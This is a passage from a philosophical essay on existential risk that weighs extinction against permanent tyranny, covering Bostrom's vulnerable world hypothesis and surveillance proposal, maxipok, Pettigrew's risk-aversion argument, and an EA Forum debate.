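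The comparison with herd immunity works best for behaviour that people copy from each other, such as bribery or littering. Herd immunity protects people by making infection rarer, but making attacks rarer might not be enough, because a single one could end humanity. A lone attacker might also have no contact with the people whose example was meant to influence him. Better neighbours and police might notice him sooner, but that would require some of the surveillance that Rakić and Ćirković fear.

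In their 2021 paper, Rakić and Ćirković propose a way to make voluntary enhancement more widespread. Rakić had earlier suggested rewarding people who accept it, for instance with lower taxes or housing allowances, but the two now think such rewards put too much pressure on everyone else. They propose making enhancement the default, so that people who do not want it have to opt out and lose some of the privileges other citizens have. These could include retirement benefits, tax reductions and equal chances of getting a job.

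This does not seem to reduce the pressure. If enhanced people pay 20 percent in tax and everyone else pays 30 percent, those who refuse enhancement are 10 points worse off, whether we call the difference a reward or a penalty. Rakić and Ćirković reply that people who refuse could form their own communities, within a minimal state that provides little more than police, courts and an army. This would protect freedom better than a compulsory programme. But it would let dangerous people avoid enhancement together, and a minimal state might struggle to detect what they were doing.

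The 2021 paper also gives moral enhancement a different purpose. Because limiting someone's free will would itself do "a degree of 'ultimate harm'", Rakić and Ćirković no longer want to justify enhancement as a way to prevent ultimate harm. They say that morality and happiness support each other, so people have a reason to choose enhancement for their own sake. That may well be true, but a programme that people join to be happier has no special connection with preventing extinction, which was the reason for offering it as the third option.

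Like Hook in 1962, Rakić and Ćirković avoid the ranking question by pointing to a better alternative. They do say briefly that totalitarianism does less harm than extinction, but they give no separate argument for this. The claim is reasonable for a regime whose subjects mostly have lives worth living, or one that people are likely to overthrow. It would be much harder to defend if the regime were permanent and kept nearly everyone in misery, especially for writers who object to repression because of what it does to each person under it.

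## Choosing when preventing one outcome makes the other likelier

If Rakić and Ćirković are right that the surveillance needed to prevent extinction could lead to totalitarianism, people who want to avoid both have to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because inventions can't be un-invented.

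Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could destroy a city with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Governments could not keep this secret for long or confiscate all the glass and metal. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be 8,000 people today.

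His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries think their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

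Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives through moral enhancement when weapons are so easy to use. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack, and devastating civilization would take somewhere between 1 and 10,000 attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the number of willing attackers to 5,000 would prevent devastation only if more than 5,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

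Bostrom therefore considers policing and global government. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings, and if something looks suspicious, an officer watches the video and can send police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of what the world produces. But an attack could begin in a single country that refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, so some global authority might have to force it to join.

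Bostrom acknowledges that the same powers could protect despots from rebellion. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress". He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. He thinks the hypothesis provides one reason to build the Panopticon, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He leaves the other reasons for others to weigh, and does not conclude that anyone should build it.

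That weighing is difficult partly because Bostrom sets a fairly low threshold for devastation: anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population. Humanity could recover from a loss of that size. If humanity has a million years left, with a constant population and an average life of 80 years, losing 15 percent of one generation removes about 0.001 percent of the future's value. On the total view, a 1 in 80,000 chance of a permanent dictatorship that removed 95 percent of that value would do as much expected harm as that loss.

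The comparison changes if the devastation might lead to extinction. If the chance of that were 1 percent, the expected loss would be about 1 percent of the future, and it could be worth accepting nearly a 1 percent risk of permanent dictatorship to prevent the devastation. The comparison would also change for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, because the devastation would kill more than a billion of them.

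Waiting until a black ball appears may not work either, because a global surveillance system would take years to build, while somebody could publish instructions for a new weapon tomorrow. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but he admits that a later government could switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate.

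Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times could lower the risk of tyranny if it replaces a worse one that people would otherwise build in a crisis. Suppose a hasty system has a 20 percent chance of leading to permanent tyranny and a careful one has a 5 percent chance. Building the careful one now is safer only if the chance that people would otherwise build the hasty one is above 25 percent. His argument therefore depends on that chance, which he does not estimate.

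In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) responds to an earlier version of the argument. He doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right about the trend, the case for surveillance is weaker but the danger of tyranny is unchanged.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that the wider approach to existential risk they trace to Bostrom leads to dangerous ways of preventing catastrophe and is open to misuse, since a threat to all of humanity can seem to justify exceptional measures. They want more democratic control over such decisions. Democratic control would help in ordinary times but might not help much after an attack. Bostrom expects that if people had just seen a few great cities destroyed, many would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

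### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against it with a case called "Strong World Government". Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1 percent chance they will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce this chance to zero. But it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time.

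A 5 percent loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows maxipok therefore ignores it and chooses the world government.

To show what the rule leaves out, the paper divides an action's effect into two parts. Let P<sub>b</sub> be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing, and K<sub>b</sub> the expected value of the future if we do nothing and avoid one. Let P<sub>x</sub> and K<sub>x</sub> be the same quantities if we take action x. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

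P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The first part on the right is the action's "existential impact", which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, with a future free of catastrophe worth 1 if we do nothing:

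- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- total: −0.04

The government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. It would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 percent.

This formula is less useful for comparing extinction with severe repression, because it treats every existential catastrophe as worth 0. Suppose a free future is worth 100, and a policy reduces the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent but creates a 5 percent risk of a harsh permanent dictatorship worth minus 20. The total risk of catastrophe is still 10 percent, so both parts of the formula are 0. But expected value falls from 90 to 89, because the policy replaces half the risk of extinction with an equal risk of something worse.

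We can avoid the problem by valuing each outcome separately. Suppose a world government would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction but might become a permanent regime. The table shows the highest chance of a permanent regime that would be worth accepting, and what maxipok would allow if only losses above 90 percent count as existential catastrophes.

| Value of the permanent regime | Highest chance worth accepting | Highest chance under maxipok |
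|---|---|---|
| 95 | 20% | Any |
| 40 | 1.7% | Any |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1% |
| −20 | 0.83% | 1% |
| −100 | 0.5% | 1% |

Maxipok works well for regimes about as bad as extinction, but it is too tolerant of the worst regimes and far too tolerant of moderately bad ones. It would allow a government certain to become a permanent dictatorship worth 40, giving up 60 percent of the future's value to prevent a 1 percent risk.

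### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok would be safer if moderately bad futures hardly ever happened. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption "Dichotomy". It holds that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or some very high amount, and that we can't move it outside those two ranges. If Dichotomy is true, no world government could make the future permanently 5 percent worse. Bostrom suggested something similar when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad.

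The assumption seems doubtful when we imagine a permanent dictator. Depending on what the dictator wanted, the future could be nearly perfect, completely terrible, or anything in between. But three arguments for Dichotomy deserve an answer.

Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually approach the best possible one, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. One reason to expect this is that luxuries bring less and less satisfaction. Suppose the next unit a ruler spends on himself is worth 1,000 divided by the number he already spends that way, while each unit he spends on his ideals is always worth 1. He will spend only 1,000 units on himself, so if he owns a million, 99.9 percent will go to his ideals.

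This argument shows that rich people might spend most of their wealth on ideals, but not that their ideals would be good ones. A sincere theocrat might use that 99.9 percent to build temples and enforce orthodoxy. Some selfish desires may also have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies.

A different argument is that there is a limit to how good any future can be, and that we could come close to it fairly easily. If a hundred billion people were living in freedom, peace and great happiness, hardly anyone would give up that future for a 0.1 percent chance of an even better one and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If such a world is already near the limit, perhaps humanity will either die out or achieve nearly everything worth achieving.

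However, suffering does not seem to have a similar limit. Torturing ten times as many people seems about ten times as bad. So even if all good futures had nearly the same value, bad ones could differ enormously, and making a terrible regime smaller or less cruel would be very important.

Assuming that good is limited and bad is unlimited could also undermine the case for survival. There are about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so the worst possible future could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best one is good. If the probability of that worst future were more than about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>, humanity's survival would have negative expected value, which is the opposite of what someone defending maxipok wants to show.

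The last argument is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If valorium is a thousand times better than anything else people are likely to produce, any future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison.

The evidence for this is mixed. Russell wrote that love had brought him such ecstasy that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of it. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But in straw polls by MacAskill's research organisation, Forethought, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They may have been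 unable to imagine how good those experiences would be, or especially afraid of dying.

Even if valorium is that much better, different groups might control different parts of space. If those who wanted to produce it controlled 30 percent of the resources, the future would have about 30 percent of the best possible value. A treaty that raised their share to 31 percent would make the future better without preventing any existential catastrophe. I find this the most convincing reply because it works even if the argument about valorium is right. It is weaker if a single regime controls everything, but in that case the value of the future depends on what that regime wants.

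Someone who rejects Dichotomy can still defend a focus on extinction by arguing that smaller losses do not last. If the world government's 5 percent loss affected only the first 10,000 years of a million-year future, it would remove just 0.05 percent of the total value, and preventing a 1 percent risk of extinction would easily be worth it. The loss would have to last 200,000 years to equal the expected loss from that risk.

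But if every regime eventually falls, even the most cruel, we have reason to focus on preventing extinction rather than existential catastrophe in general. We also have reason to ensure that regimes can fall. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends laws that expire unless people renew them, and institutions that give no single country or company too much power. These measures would make a world government less dangerous, although a dictator could still abolish elections and renew the laws himself.

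### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

The calculations so far multiply each value by its probability. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that it can be reasonable to give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. He shows that even a moderate aversion to risk could then favour bringing about human extinction.

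Pettigrew's example of ordinary caution is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, while at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value, 50 rather than 49, but it seems rational for her to choose the first.

He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows this. It replaces each probability p with R(p), where the function R represents a person's attitude to risk. An outcome's weight is R of the probability of getting something at least that good, minus R of the probability of getting something better. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. Pettigrew mostly uses R(p) = p<sup>1.5</sup>, which makes an even chance of seeing 100 species worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

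He applies the theory to four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The weights in the last column follow from his probabilities.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with R(p) = p<sup>1.5</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and very happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.00001 | 0.00000003 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10<sup>11</sup> | About 0.99 | About 0.985 |
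| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.01 | About 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 0.0000001 | 0.00000015 |

The miserable future could be one of lasting repression. Pettigrew suggests that most people in it might be slaves of a small oligarchy. In an ordinary expected value calculation, this future matters much less than the very happy one because it is a hundred times less likely. Spending that reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would add about a billion years of extremely happy life in expectation.

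Buchak's theory reverses this. The weight of the very happy future falls by a factor of more than 300, while the weight of the miserable one rises by half. The miserable future then has about five times as much weight as the very happy one, so making survival more likely makes the overall prospect worse. Pettigrew concludes that a moderately risk-averse person who accepts the other assumptions should support a charity working for a peaceful, painless end to humanity over one that prevents extinction.

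Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would want to go on and three to turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone making a dangerous decision for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, he thinks the same principle might require even a risk-loving donor to favour extinction.

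Many people will treat this argument as a *reductio*, which shows that at least one premise must be false because the premises together imply something unacceptable. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject the assumption that value consists of total human happiness, or the assumption that we should judge acts only by their results. He remains agnostic, and he hopes the argument will not change anybody's charitable giving.

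If great art and science made the very happy future better without making the miserable one worse, preventing extinction could again be the better choice. But at this moderate level of risk aversion, they would have to make the happy future at least two and a half times as valuable. Pettigrew also considers the view that we owe it to past generations to continue the species, and replies that they would not have wanted it to continue in universal misery.

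We could also reject the principle about cautious people. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) question whether we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They also argue that the case for considering future people's attitudes is weakened by the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect who will exist. The climbers will exist whatever their leader decides, but most future people would never exist if humanity died out, so it is less clear that we are taking a risk on their behalf.

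I think the probabilities deserve more suspicion than they have received. Pettigrew shows that his result holds whatever the risk of extinction, but it depends on the very happy future being extremely unlikely. Suppose the very happy future had a probability of 10 percent and the miserable future 0.1 percent, so that the first was still a hundred times more likely. With the same attitude to risk, their weights would be about 0.032 and 0.0015, and preventing extinction would be better. Moderate caution therefore favours extinction only if a very good future is very unlikely, or if lasting misery is much more likely than Pettigrew assumes.

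### The Existential Choices debate

From March 17 to 23, 2025, the EA Forum, an online discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate about a similar choice. According to the forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, users considered whether an additional person or donation would do more good by making extinction less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive, and marked their answers on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

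The debate defined "our extinction" as the extinction of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if AI systems killed every human and then built their own civilization, this might count as survival. One voter in Toby Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) ignored this definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning. Tremlett, who ran the debate, proposed counting AI systems as survivors only if they mattered morally. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about morality would then also disagree about what counted as extinction.

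Many of those who favoured preventing extinction thought it was easier to achieve. Tremlett added that most moral theories support preventing extinction, whereas a vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today. This is a good reason to be wary of locking in our own ideals, but also a reason to stop others from locking in theirs.

On the other side, some voters saw no value in creating future people for their own sake, and one thought the far future would probably be bad on average. Another voter was optimistic about controlling AI but feared that governments or companies would use it to lock humanity into a dystopia.

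Participants in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) disagreed widely about the risk of extinction this century. One put it well below 1 percent. MacAskill guessed that the chance of reaching a point of no return was 1 to 5 percent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would wipe out the biosphere unless governments enforced a global moratorium. A world government that removed the whole risk but made the future 5 percent less valuable would not be worth having at the lowest estimate, but would be well worth having at the highest.

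Mogensen worried that the effects of improving values and institutions would fade unless some event locked them in, whereas extinction would be permanent. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he had not thought much about it.

MacAskill argued that preventing extinction would attract more money in any case. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a disaster that would kill them all. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions could be used this way. But MacAskill's broader point does not depend on the figure. People already have selfish reasons to prevent their own deaths, and fewer reasons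 to care who will govern distant stars.

One forum user thought the debate was a mistake, because few projects clearly help with only one of the two goals and discussing such trade-offs in public could alienate potential allies. The first reason may hold for much work on AI safety, which could prevent both extinction and tyranny, but a worldwide surveillance system could help prevent extinction while making tyranny more likely.
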